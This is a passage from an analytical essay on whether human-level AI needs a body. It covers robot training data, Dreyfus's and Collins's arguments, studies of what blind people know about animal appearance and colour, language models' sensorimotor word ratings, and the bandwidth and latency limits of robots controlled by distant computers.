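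Arkhangelskiy's operators raise a similar difficulty for Brooks. They moved every item with a two-fingered gripper that has nothing like a human sense of touch, so the gripper's lack of touch cannot explain why the programs left half the items behind. Brooks could fairly answer that moving spoons between bins is not dexterity. He prefers tests from a list by his colleague Benjie Holson, such as hanging up a shirt that has one sleeve inside out, or cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

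### Replies from people who build the systems

Sergey Levine, who co-founded Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, also doubts that developers should start with video. In a 2026 interview on The Peterman Pod, titled *Sergey Levine*, he compared a robot to a person watching a cook, who understands what adding salt involves because she has done it herself. Levine thinks a program should likewise learn from robots first, and can then use video.

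He had some evidence for this. When his colleagues trained a program on a small amount of robot data, it represented human and robot movements quite differently. When they trained it on a lot of data from many robots, it represented a human and a robot doing the same task in almost the same way, even before they had trained it on any human data. This suggests that a robot can learn from video which steps a task involves. The result doesn't answer Brooks's point about force, because a program that can recognise someone tightening a lid may still be unable to turn one with the right force.

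Other researchers have started to record more than video. *TouchBridge* (2026) collected human demonstrations that included touch, converted them for a robot, and trained a program on 60 of them for each of four tasks. The program succeeded 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 77.5 per cent when it was trained on 60 teleoperated demonstrations. In *Pixel* (2026), programs trained only on sensor recordings of people scored 85 per cent for progress on two tasks, and adding robot data raised this to 94.3 per cent.

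These results count against the idea that a robot can learn only through its own body, since most of what it needed came from people's bodies. They don't support training on video alone, because the researchers collected richer data, as Brooks recommended. Unlike Kota and colleagues' experiment, neither comparison isolates the contribution of touch.

Robots also have far less training data than language models. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, told The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train language models. Eight hours of teleoperation produces only eight hours of data, so 10,000 people operating robots for eight hours every day would take about 30 years to record 100,000 years of continuous movement.

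Goldberg's comparison depends on robots needing at least as much data as chatbots. They need less for a single task, since the programs in *FreeSpeed* learned from 50 demonstrations each. Nobody knows how much data a robot would need to handle whatever it finds in an unfamiliar kitchen. Goldberg did not expect humanoid butlers or surgeons within ten years, while Levine expected useful robots in under ten years, starting in workplaces where the tasks are predictable. Levine and Brooks both have a commercial interest. Brooks's company makes wheeled robots for warehouses and competes with humanoid makers for investment.

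### What robots can and cannot do in late 2026

Williams (2026), in *Faster than Bolt, but clumsy*, reports that a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree reached 45.6 kilometres an hour in August and beat Usain Bolt's time for the 100 metres. It had trouble slowing down afterwards, and videos showed prototypes crashing into barriers.

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, according to an estimate by Counterpoint Research that HumanoidMegaHub reported in December. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. Modern Robotics' *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026), updated on 30 November, describes most humanoids as research machines, showpieces, or early factory and warehouse workers.

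The best robots can now do many tasks that their developers have trained them for, such as folding towels, pouring drinks and packing boxes. They almost never fail at some of these tasks, and they can be as fast as a person operating the same robot. But they still cannot do ordinary housework in an unfamiliar home as reliably as a person.

Levine gave examples of what goes wrong. A robot that could not open a kitchen drawer opened the oven next to it and began putting the utensils in there. Another dropped a plate on the floor, drove to where the plate was out of its camera's view, and recorded it as clean. A third made espresso for 13 hours, but a person gave it a new instruction about every five minutes. He said that getting from 95 to 100 per cent reliability was not yet a solved problem.

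The last few per cent of reliability matter because household jobs have many steps. A robot that handles each dish correctly 95 per cent of the time will clear a table of 20 dishes without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent for each dish, it would succeed 98 per cent of the time.

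## Learning about the world without the usual senses: people and language models

A robot's program lacks the decades of seeing and handling things that its human operator has had. Some people also lack much of that experience, because they have never seen or have never used their hands. Their knowledge is a test of the learning claim, that some knowledge or skill comes only through bodily experience. It also bears on the constitution claim, that intelligence partly consists in having and using a body. Language models are a more extreme test, since some have learned only from text.

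### Two arguments that understanding depends on the body

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case that a computer needs a body, in a 1967 paper, *Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent*, and a 1972 book, *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that people understand ordinary things mainly through their skill in dealing with them. Someone recognises a chair because she has sat on hundreds of them, not because she compares it with a list of features, and the same experience lets her see that a tree stump would do as a seat. Her body acquired that skill through practice, and words could not have supplied it. On this view, a computer could store any number of sentences about chairs and still lack the skill that lets people understand them.

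Dreyfus applied the same reasoning to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. A lion's legs don't bend the right way for sitting on a chair, so Dreyfus thought that lions would not share our concept of a chair. Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, adds in *Interactional Imogen* (2020) that Dreyfus had to claim that nobody can coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level. Collins debated these questions with Dreyfus on and off from the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017.

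Selinger (2008) points out in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence* that Dreyfus did not argue against every possible thinking machine. Dreyfus saw no reason in principle why engineers could not build an artificial agent with a body, provided its components were enough like a person's.

In 1999, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made the broader claim that people use metaphor to build abstract concepts out of bodily experience, as summarised in *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026). For example, we speak of grasping an idea because we model understanding on holding an object. We think of time as movement through space, and of "more" as "up" because a pile gets taller as we add to it. On this account, creatures with different bodies would have different concepts.

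Even if Lakoff and Johnson are right about where these concepts came from, new speakers may not need the original experience to learn them. A child can learn that prices are rising without first stacking objects. Blind children and adults use words such as "look" and "see" appropriately, literally and figuratively, according to *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*.

*Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* attributes to Vittorio Gallese and Lakoff the radical view that understanding a word means partly re-running the brain's circuits for sensing and moving. In support, researchers have found that action words activate the motor cortex, which controls movement. But *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* notes a worry that much of this evidence is only correlational. The motor cortex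 might become active as a side effect, after the reader has understood the word. A better test is to find people who have never had the relevant experience and see what they understand.

### Madeleine

Doug Lenat, a computer scientist who worked on giving computers common sense, argued that a computer could master language without a working body because a woman called Madeleine had done so. She was a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in his 1985 book *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. She had been blind and in a wheelchair all her life, and she could not use her hands even for simple tasks. She had learned largely from conversation and from being read to, yet she was fluent, well informed and clearly intelligent.

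Madeleine's case is strong evidence against any theory that intelligence requires sight or skilled hands. It also counts against Dreyfus's account of the chair, if that account requires a person to have walked up to chairs and used them in the normal way. But she could hear, speak and feel, so her case doesn't show what would happen to someone with no senses at all.

The rest of her story is less helpful to Lenat. Sacks found that her hands had normal sensation, and he asked the nurses to leave her food slightly out of reach. At about sixty, she reached out and picked up a bagel for the first time, and she later took up modelling in clay. The books people had read to her had not taught her to pick things up. Her case is therefore a counterexample to the learning claim for language and general knowledge, but it illustrates the claim for manual skill.

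### Talking like a physicist

Collins at first agreed with Lenat, and he had evidence from his own career. Since 1972, he had studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves. He could not do their practical work, but he learned to talk enough like them to pass as one in a version of Turing's imitation game. He calls this interactional expertise, meaning fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out.

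Collins argues that specialists constantly depend on what they learn through talk. People on a large physics project have each mastered perhaps one practical job, but they have to coordinate with many colleagues whose jobs they cannot do. They learn what is hard or risky about those jobs by talking to these colleagues. Gary Sanders managed the gravitational-wave project LIGO and then the construction of a giant telescope. If people could understand only what they had practised, nobody could run such projects. Collins does not think that talk is enough to learn the physical skills themselves, such as riding a bicycle.

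Collins's success with the physicists shows less about bodies than he first supposed. He had never built a detector, but he had handled other objects all his life and could see the physicists' equipment. Selinger argued that a person with a body can extrapolate from one activity to another. Collins replied that without some limit on extrapolation, practising any one thing would let a person understand everything, and there would be no specialists. It is fair to ask for a limit, but his reply doesn't show that someone could understand physics without any physical experience to extrapolate from.

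### The body a person needs and the bodies a community needs

Collins's reply is most useful where it distinguishes an individual from the community whose language she learns. English has a word for chairs because most of its speakers sit on them. A person who has never sat on one can still learn the word from people who have. Collins thought a lion cub that could talk would also be able to learn it if it grew up among people, despite having a lion's legs. We would fail to understand an ordinary talking lion because it would have lived almost entirely among other lions.

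If this is right, Dreyfus was correct that human concepts depend on human bodies, but wrong to conclude that everyone who has the concepts must have such a body. This strengthens the case that a language model in a data centre could have human concepts without a body, because it has learned from text by people who have sat down, cooked, fallen over and given birth.

Collins (2008), in *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus*, predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing test until someone embedded it in social life, though he expected it to need at most a minimal body. Language models have since passed for people in short typed conversations. Collins could answer that those tests were not demanding enough. He could also say that learning from a vast amount of human writing is a way of being embedded in social life, but then it is hard to see what result would have counted against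 his prediction.

By 2020 Collins had partly withdrawn his support for Lenat. His doubts began when he imagined aliens whose brains might be too unlike ours for us ever to learn their language. He then saw that cats and dogs raise the same problem, since many grow up in human families, surrounded by conversation, and none has become fluent. Collins concluded that learning a human language requires the right type of brain. Human brains evolved together with human bodies, including the apparatus for speech. Madeleine inherited such a brain, although her body was unusual. A computer has no such brain, so her success does not show that a computer could do the same.

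This is a sound objection to Lenat's inference, but it leaves open what a computer could learn. The objection is that a learner needs the right sort of brain, and the only known way to get one was for a species with the right bodies to evolve it. Collins accepted that if engineers could build a machine that worked like a human brain, it could learn a culture through language alone, without a body that could take part in the culture's practices. He wrote that AI research was trying to find out whether they could build one without evolution. Language models don't work just like brains, but they have acquired a fluency that no dog has, without an evolutionary history.

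Another answer, from Dreyfus and his allies, is that Collins misunderstands what it is to have a body (*On interactional expertise*, 2004). In *The trouble with madeleine*, Collins reports the charge that he treats the body as no more than the sum of its parts. His critics argue that Madeleine has a front and a back, can feel herself tilt, and knows hunger, pain and the company of other people, so she is not a person with the body subtracted. Collins calls this a generalised body. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, a four-part exchange between Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007), Dreyfus granted that both of the others had a point but maintained that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

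The constitution claim is easiest to defend when the body it requires is the generalised body. Every human and every dog has one, so comparisons among people or animals can neither support nor refute the claim that intelligence requires it. Collins complains that defenders of the claim have never said which senses a body could lose before too little remained. Until they do, they can say that any disabled person has enough of a body, however few senses she has, and that any machine has too little.

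### How blind people picture animals

Sacks described one patient, Madeleine, and was not running an experiment, but psychologists have since compared groups of blind and sighted people. The philosopher John Locke thought that a blind person might learn to say that marigolds are yellow but think "yellow" referred to their texture. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education.

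In the main task, each participant sorted 30 cards with animal names in Braille or print into piles, first by the animals' shape, then by skin texture and then by colour. For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that put the two together, then correlated the results. A correlation of 1 means that two patterns are the same, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The last column of the table shows how easily sighted people put each feature into words, with higher values when they described their piles briefly and in the same terms as one another.

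| Feature | Blind group with sighted group | Average sighted person with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.47 |

Blind people knew a great deal about the shape and skin of animals that most of them had probably never touched, but they knew least about colour. If they had learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour, because it is much easier to tell someone that a rhinoceros is grey than to describe its shape. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a crow is a bird can infer that it has wings and feathers, but not that it is black.

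The mistakes fit this explanation. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe was the odd one out in shape, 65 per cent of the sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63 per cent of the blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Inference was sometimes more accurate than sight. Fifty-five per cent of the blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, whereas most of the sighted participants said skin. Shark scales are too fine to see easily.

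Blind people knew less about the details. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, close to the 19 of 20 sighted participants who did, but only the sighted group consistently ranked bears as bigger than cows. When participants put 13 animals in order of size, sighted people agreed with a separate sighted group 81 per cent of the time, while blind people agreed with that group 50 per cent of the time.

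Locke's followers explain the gap between shape and colour differently. A blind person has felt round things, so the word "round" means something to her, but she has never experienced yellow. Kim and colleagues admit that their data cannot rule out this explanation. If correct, it would support the learning claim, because the blind participants would owe their knowledge of shape to touch. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* offers some evidence that touch plays a role. Blind people used gestures to represent animals and large objects less often than sighted people did, but there was no such difference for objects that people can pick up and use.

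### What blind people know about colour

Colour can be used to test the two explanations against each other, because it can't be felt or heard. If Locke was right, blind people should understand colour badly even when they could work out the answer, whereas if Kim and colleagues were right, blind people should do well whenever there is a reason for a thing's colour.

In a second study by Kim's group, blind people often named the wrong colour for familiar things. *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (Indiana Public Media, 2022) mentions the answer that polar bears are black because this helps them absorb heat and stay warm. The theory is sensible, and a polar bear's skin is black under its fur. Blind and sighted people gave very similar explanations of why things have the colours they do. They also made similar judgments about how likely two things of the same kind were to be the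 same colour, even for objects the researchers had invented and set on a remote island.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, then asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. Bright colours would help one object in each pair serve its purpose but would be useless or distracting on the other. Nineteen of the sighted people took the test first, and their estimates correlated at 0.72 on average with those of the other 40. The average for blind people was 0.59. Both groups gave more colours to the objects that bright colours would help, and by about the same amount.

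Their reasons differed. A sighted participant said that the fairy tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that colours grab a child's attention. The blind participants could apply what they knew to objects that nobody had described to them, so they had not just learned a list of facts by rote. This is hard to reconcile with Locke's view that the word "yellow" means nothing to a blind person. It is also evidence against a general form of the learning claim, because they understood a good deal about colour without ever having experienced it.

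Blind people still don't know what yellow looks like, and someone who thinks human-level AI needs a body and senses may say that this is the knowledge that matters. It does matter for some work, such as painting, but the same experiments give no sign that lacking it makes anyone reason less well. Blind and sighted participants did not differ when they sorted animals by where they live, which people can learn without seeing the animals.

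Hauptman and colleagues put the same questions to a version of GPT-4 that they describe as trained only on text. Its estimates correlated at 0.50 with those of each group, less than the two groups' estimates correlated with each other. One of its explanations included the phrase "most I've seen", which could only have come from people who had seen something. Yet text-trained models are better than blind people at naming typical colours. GPT-4 gives brown for aardvarks and pink for axolotls, while in one earlier study only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow and polar bears white. GPT-4 was trained on far more text than they had read, so the gaps in their knowledge were probably due more to a lack of exposure to these facts than to a lack of sight.

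### Flowers, torsos and language models

The largest comparison of this sort also covers the other senses and movement. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of about 4,442 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. They compared these with human ratings from two earlier projects, one with 829 people and the other with 3,500.

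Seven of the 18 rating scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, had no direct link to a sense or a body part. Six were about senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five were about movement, such as how much they experience it with their torso. The researchers measured how closely each model agreed with individual people and compared that with how closely individual people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model did worse.

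| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| No direct link to sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

Agreement was therefore highest for abstract features, lower for sensory ones and lowest for movement. This decline is probably not a statistical artifact, because there were far fewer pairs of people to compare on the sensory and motor scales, which should have made a model less likely to be marked as worse.

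The table also shows how much depends on the model. GPT-4 reached the human standard on six of the eleven sensory and motor scales, while the other three models reached it on none. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's average ratings at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for the hands and arms, compared with 0.64 for how exciting a word is. Anyone who claims that models without bodies can't know about bodily experience would have to explain why the best of the four did so well.

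Xu and colleagues suspected that training on images had helped. As far as they knew, GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was largest on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in that advantage, and for 26 per cent of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. Ratings for touch improved too, perhaps because things that look soft often feel soft. If so, a model can use one sense to make up for some of those it lacks, much as blind people use touch to learn about shape.

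The evidence about images is weaker than it appears from these percentages. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI did not publish the details of its training. Hauptman and colleagues treated a 2023 version of GPT-4 as a model of language alone, while Xu and colleagues treated one from the same year as a model that had learned from images. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text only, performed about as well as GPT-4. Better training on text may therefore explain much of the improvement.

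They offer two explanations for the poor results on movement: understanding movement depends more on having a body, or people seldom write about details such as which muscles they use to sit down. The second explanation is compatible with Collins's theory, because he thinks language can pass on a practice only if its practitioners talk about it. His example is soldiers, who are reluctant to describe the front line to people who have not been there. Researchers could test the two explanations by training a model on many detailed descriptions of movement by physiotherapists and dance teachers. If its motor ratings then matched people's, a shortage of text would explain the earlier results.

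All four models date from 2023, and later results are mixed. Larger models come closer to people when rating words for their links to the senses and the body. But when models produce words freely, they do not draw on those links as people do. In one such experiment, no model's correlation with people rose above 0.37, while people's correlation with one another was above 0.9. Other researchers have found that the concepts models form from text alone predict human judgments and resemble patterns of brain activity. Current models seem to contain a lot of information about bodily experience but to use it less than people do unless prompted to.

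This difference from people need not be a defect. The ratings measure how much people feel they experience a flower with their torso, and a botanist who gave unusual answers would be no worse at botany. A low score would matter more if the model also failed practical questions, such as whether a person carrying a full tray can open a door with her hip, but Xu and colleagues did not test this.

Their better argument for a body is that it makes learning more efficient. Reading the text that went into GPT-3 would take a person about 20,000 years. A child learns to talk from a tiny fraction as much language, with the help of eyes, hands and people who respond to her. A body may be a very good way to learn about the world without being the only way. The examples of Madeleine's hands and Collins's bicycle suggest that manual skill remains the exception. Brooks made a similar argument about robots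 that learn from video without a sense of touch.

### Embodiment as a condition of general intelligence

In July 2026, Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, tried to set out what any general intelligence would need. He lists 23 conditions and examines six in depth, including embodiment. He states the embodiment condition as the constitution claim, saying that the limits a body imposes, such as its need for energy and the close link between sensing and moving, are part of intelligence and not just the circumstances in which human intelligence arose.

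One of Bakshi's arguments concerns the order of learning. A child handles cups before she can say "cup". Engineers reverse this order when they take a model already trained on text and images and train it to control a robot. Bakshi thinks the robot's concepts still come mostly from language, with some movement added. He is right about the order, but Madeleine also knew about bread long before she picked up a bagel, and he gives no evidence that concepts acquired in the reverse order work less well.

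He also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients who could still reason logically but consistently made bad decisions. Damasio believed they could no longer use signals from their bodies, such as a sinking feeling about a risky choice. This is some evidence that people use such feelings when they decide. But the patients had damaged brains and ordinary bodies, so they are a poor test of how a mind works without a body.

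Bakshi's conclusion about embodiment is more cautious than his statement of the condition. He calls embodiment "more contested" than two of his other conditions, and says the strong claim that a system without a body cannot achieve general intelligence goes beyond the evidence. His more moderate view is that bodily experience provides mental structures that training on language alone cannot. But he also requires each condition on his list to be necessary for any general intelligence, not just the human kind. By that rule, embodiment should come off the list until there is better evidence. Even the moderate view goes further than the evidence from Xu and colleagues, who showed only that four models from 2023 mostly lacked such structures, not that language training cannot provide them.

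### Disabled people and a strict body requirement

The strict version, in which an agent is as intelligent as a human only if its senses and limbs are comparable to a typical person's, would have put Madeleine below human level for most of her life. It would do the same to many people who are paralysed or both deaf and blind, as Helen Keller was. Hardly anyone who wants to exclude the remote supercomputer would accept that, and rightly so, since nobody who talked to Madeleine could have doubted her intelligence.

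Applying the requirement to species would let Madeleine meet it, because human beings typically have hands and eyes, but it would make her intelligence depend on other people's bodies, when the evidence for it was her own conversation. Defenders of the constitution claim do better to require only a generalised body, which she had, though they then have to give up the demand for equipment comparable to a human's. A box on wheels with a microphone, a tilt sensor and a battery gauge might then qualify, unless they can explain why its sensors don't count as senses.

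Defenders of requiring a robot can best reply by dropping the constitution claim. They can say that "human-level" is a standard for the range of things a machine can do and was never meant for grading people. Many people fall short of any such standard. Very few could do practically any cognitive task, from translating Korean to proving theorems, and nobody thinks less of the rest as human beings. Someone who wants to know when machines will be able to take over all human work has good reason to include clearing tables. On that standard, a data centre that cannot clear a table falls short because there is a job it cannot do, just as a robot waiter that cannot translate Korean would.

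## Robots controlled by distant computers: bandwidth and delay

One way to enable a data centre to clear a table is to give it control of a robot. The computers can stay where they are and exchange signals with the robot, like the stationary brain in one of Turing's 1948 designs. Whether the computers and robot together count as an agent with a body depends on how good the link is, and on whether any link could be good enough.

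### Dennett's brain in a vat

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined this arrangement with a human brain in place of the computer. In his comic story *Where Am I?* (Dennett, 1978), the Pentagon asks Dennett to recover a warhead stuck a mile under Tulsa. Its radiation harms only brains, so surgeons remove his and keep it alive in a vat in Houston. They replace each severed nerve connection with a pair of tiny radio transceivers, and tell him that this merely stretches the nerves. He wakes up, walks down a corridor and looks at his own brain. He tries to think of himself as being in the vat but can't.

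The radio links fail one after another while he is under Tulsa. He loses his hearing, his voice, the use of his right hand and then his sight. When the last link breaks, he is suddenly a brain in Houston with no body. He is frightened but can still reason, and he is pleased with a new argument about the soul. The engineers later connect him to a new body and reveal that they have built a computer copy of his brain, called Hubert. A switch determines whether the brain or Hubert controls the body. He flips it in the middle of a sentence and keeps talking without a pause.

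Hubert is a remote supercomputer with a human body. It uses the same eyes and hands as the brain, so it satisfies even the strictest version of the comparison claim. Anyone who thinks that the brain in the vat is intelligent but Hubert isn't must object to something other than a missing body, such as what Hubert is made of. Dennett stipulates that the copy works, so the story is not evidence that anyone could build Hubert. But it does make it hard to believe that distance itself matters. As the surgeons point out, moving the brain an inch inside the skull would not impair Dennett's mind, and it is difficult to name a distance at which the impairment would begin.

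Dennett thought that distance would affect physical skill. In his story, when his brain and body are more than a few miles apart, he can hardly follow a moving object with his eyes and no longer hits a slow curve ball well. He was right that delay impairs such skills but wrong about the distances. Radio signals travel about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a separation of 10 kilometres adds less than a tenth of a millisecond to a round trip. Between Houston and Tulsa, roughly 700 kilometres apart, the round trip takes about 5 milliseconds. A fast human nerve carries signals at about 50 metres a second, or 20 milliseconds per metre, so signals from Dennett's brain to his feet had always taken longer than a radio signal would take to reach Tulsa and return.

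The radio links also leave out the body's chemistry. Dennett can drink as much as he likes without getting drunk, because the alcohol in his blood no longer reaches his brain. After losing his body he panics, but without a pounding heart or a rush of adrenaline. Defenders of the constitution claim could say that this chemistry is part of how people think, and Damasio's patients give them some support. However, hormones take seconds or minutes to act, so even a very slow link could report their levels to the brain.

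### Haugeland's test for separate parts

Dennett's surgeons assume that the brain and the body are separate parts connected by a great many wires. The philosopher John Haugeland rejected that picture in *Mind embodied and embedded*, a chapter of his 1998 book *Having Thought*. He argued that mind, body and world mix so closely that they are hardly distinct.

Haugeland borrowed a way of dividing systems into parts from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. Two parts are separate if they meet at an interface, a point of contact where the interactions are "well-defined, reliable and relatively simple". (The philosopher Andy Clark quotes this definition in *Reinventing Ourselves* to criticise it.) A lamp and a power station are separate by this test, because only current at a fixed voltage passes between them. Haugeland suggests that nerves, by contrast, carry heavy traffic "without any simple,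 well-defined structure", so that mind and body form "a single closely-knit unity". (Meditative Transcorporealities' *from Having Thought* (2008) reproduces these passages.) He was describing parts like the fingers and didn't extend the claim to organs like the liver.

More bandwidth addresses part of this argument. On Haugeland's test, heavy traffic joins two things into one, regardless of the distance between them. He counted the road from Berkeley to San Jose as part of the system that finds the way there, so a computer that exchanged enough information with a robot could form a single unit with it. But his test also depends on whether the traffic has a simple structure, and extra bandwidth does not change that. Engineers deliberately make their links simple. The robot sends pictures in a standard format, and the computer sends back a list of joint positions. Only a link like the one in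 Dennett's story, which copies every nerve signal without interpreting any, would preserve the kind of traffic Haugeland described.

Clark doubted that things become a single system just because they exchange a lot of data. Computers on a very fast network do this, yet they are still separate machines, because a technician can replace one with another. Clark would look for an interface wherever parts can be easily detached and reattached.

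By that test, the programs that control robots today are separate from the robots, although a program moved to a new robot may perform poorly at first. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 can learn to control an unfamiliar two-armed robot, usually from fewer than 200 examples. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that the program's success rate rose from 24.4 to 75.6 per cent on one new robot, and from 6.7 to 53.3 per cent on another, as the hours of training for each task increased. Haugeland would expect a mind in the wrong body to start poorly, but the quick improvement suggests that much of what the program had learned did not depend on its old body.

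Even if Haugeland was right about people, his argument would not count against a remote supercomputer's intelligence. He thought the human mind might be more closely mixed with its body than any other mind, so he allowed for minds that are more separate from their bodies. A computer that can switch from one robot to another would be more separate from its body than a person is. But his test is for deciding where one component ends and the next begins, not for measuring how well either one thinks.

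### How much the link has to carry

In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) estimated how much information an eye sends. They showed films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas and recorded from the cells whose fibres lead to the brain. Each cell sent 6 to 13 bits a second on average, depending on its type. The roughly 100,000 such cells in a guinea pig's eye together send about 875,000 bits a second. A human retina has about a million, so it would send 8.75 million bits a second if its cells work at the same rate. The researchers compared this to an Ethernet connection. They treated the cells as independent, but neighbouring cells partly repeat each other, so the real figure is probably lower.

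Two human eyes would therefore send about 17.5 million bits a second, little more than 1 per cent of what one high-definition camera produces before compression. A compressed high-definition film needs 5 to 10 million bits a second, about as much as one eye sends. Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, assume that a robot can upload 19 million bits a second over 4G and 80 million over 5G. At those speeds, even 4G could just about carry what a person's eyes send to the brain.

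Touch would add little to the bandwidth a remotely controlled robot needs. If each of the 17,000 touch sensors in a human hand sent 100 bits a second, roughly ten times as much as a cell in the retina sends, the whole hand would send 1.7 million bits a second. Robots therefore lack a human sense of touch for reasons other than bandwidth.

The parts of a robot's controlling program can exchange much more data with each other than the program exchanges with the robot. Jiang and colleagues at Nvidia studied π0, a predecessor of the π0.5 program in Arkhangelskiy's test. Both are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The larger part of π0 interprets the images and the instruction, and a smaller part works out the movements. If the larger part ran on a distant server and the smaller part on the robot, the server would, by their figures,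 have to send the robot about 124 million bits for every decision, over 300 times as much as the robot's three cameras send. They calculated that this split is always slower than running the whole program on the server, and often slower than running it all on the robot.

By Haugeland's test, this robot's narrow point is between the program and the body, and the closely knit part is inside the program. One reason is that the body is so simple, with three low-resolution cameras, 14 joints and no skin. A body with as many sensors and muscles as a person's would need a wider connection.

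### How far away the computer can be

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a robot is 1,000 kilometres from its computer, a signal's round trip takes 10 milliseconds, not counting computing time. How much this delay matters depends on how quickly the robot has to respond.

People respond at several speeds. When a doctor taps someone's knee, the thigh muscle reacts in about 30 milliseconds, because the signal goes only to the spinal cord and back. If a glass begins to slip, the fingers tighten in about 70 milliseconds, before the person decides to do anything. Pressing a button when a light comes on takes about 200 milliseconds. Some robots work on shorter timescales. The humanoid robot made by the company Figure updates its movements every 5 milliseconds and its balance every millisecond.

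The table shows how far away a computer could be and still reply in time. The last column allows 28 milliseconds for a 5G connection and the program's processing. Jiang and colleagues estimated that figure for π0 running on a powerful Nvidia chip.

| Response | Time available | Greatest distance, fibre only | Greatest distance with 5G and processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update of a robot's balance | 1 ms | 100 km | none |
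| One update of a robot's movements | 5 ms | 500 km | none |
| Human knee-jerk reflex | 30 ms | 3,000 km | 200 km |
| Tightening the grip on a slipping glass | 70 ms | 7,000 km | 4,200 km |
| Human reaction to a light | 200 ms | 20,000 km | 17,200 km |

These distances are upper limits. Real cables do not run in straight lines, equipment along the way adds delay, and motors take time to move. Jiang and colleagues also assume near-perfect software, and the best real version they checked ran at 73 to 83 per cent of the predicted speed. Still, no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometres apart, so in principle a computer almost anywhere could match a person's reaction time to something seen. The falling cup takes 400 milliseconds to reach the floor. With 5G and 1,000 kilometres of fibre, the reply arrives after about 38 milliseconds, which leaves the arm about 360 milliseconds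 to move.

A computer 1,000 kilometres away cannot correct a robot's balance every millisecond using fresh information, however much bandwidth or processing speed improves. A processor in the robot, or very close to it, has to make those corrections.

The human body divides the work in a similar way. The brain starts a walk and chooses where to go, while circuits in the spinal cord produce much of the rhythm of the steps. Cats can step on a moving treadmill even after an injury has cut the spinal cord off from the brain. A person's brain still controls the legs even though the spinal cord makes the fastest corrections, and a supercomputer likewise controls a robot even if it leaves balance to a processor in the robot's hips. It is fair to count the computer, the robot and the link between them as one agent when comparing them with a human being, who has a spinal cord as well as a brain.

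### Remote brains in Tokyo and New York

In the 1990s Masayuki Inaba and his colleagues at the University of Tokyo built what they called remote-brained robots. The robots had small, light bodies with cameras, motors and radio equipment. The programs that interpreted the pictures and chose the movements ran on powerful laboratory computers that were too large for the robots to carry. One robot, with two arms and two legs, could walk, roll over and stand up.

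Some of the control still took place on board these robots. Their joints used motors of the kind made for radio-controlled models. The distant computer sent each motor an angle, and a small circuit inside the motor made the rapid corrections needed to hold the joint there until a new angle arrived.

In another test, a human controlled a robot from a distance. On 7 September 2001 the French surgeon Jacques Marescaux, in New York, used robotic arms to remove the gallbladder of a 68-year-old woman in Strasbourg. The operation took 54 minutes and had no complications. The signals travelled more than 14,000 kilometres there and back, with an average delay of 155 milliseconds. Light takes about 70 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, so the equipment added more than half of the delay, probably largely by compressing and decompressing the video.

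Surgery can tolerate a delayed link because a patient under anaesthetic hardly moves, so the surgeon can work slowly. In the transatlantic gallbladder operation, other surgeons were at the woman's side in case something went wrong. The operation shows that a skilled person can do delicate work across an ocean under those conditions. Catching a thrown object over the same link would be much harder.

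### Dividing the work between the cloud and the robot

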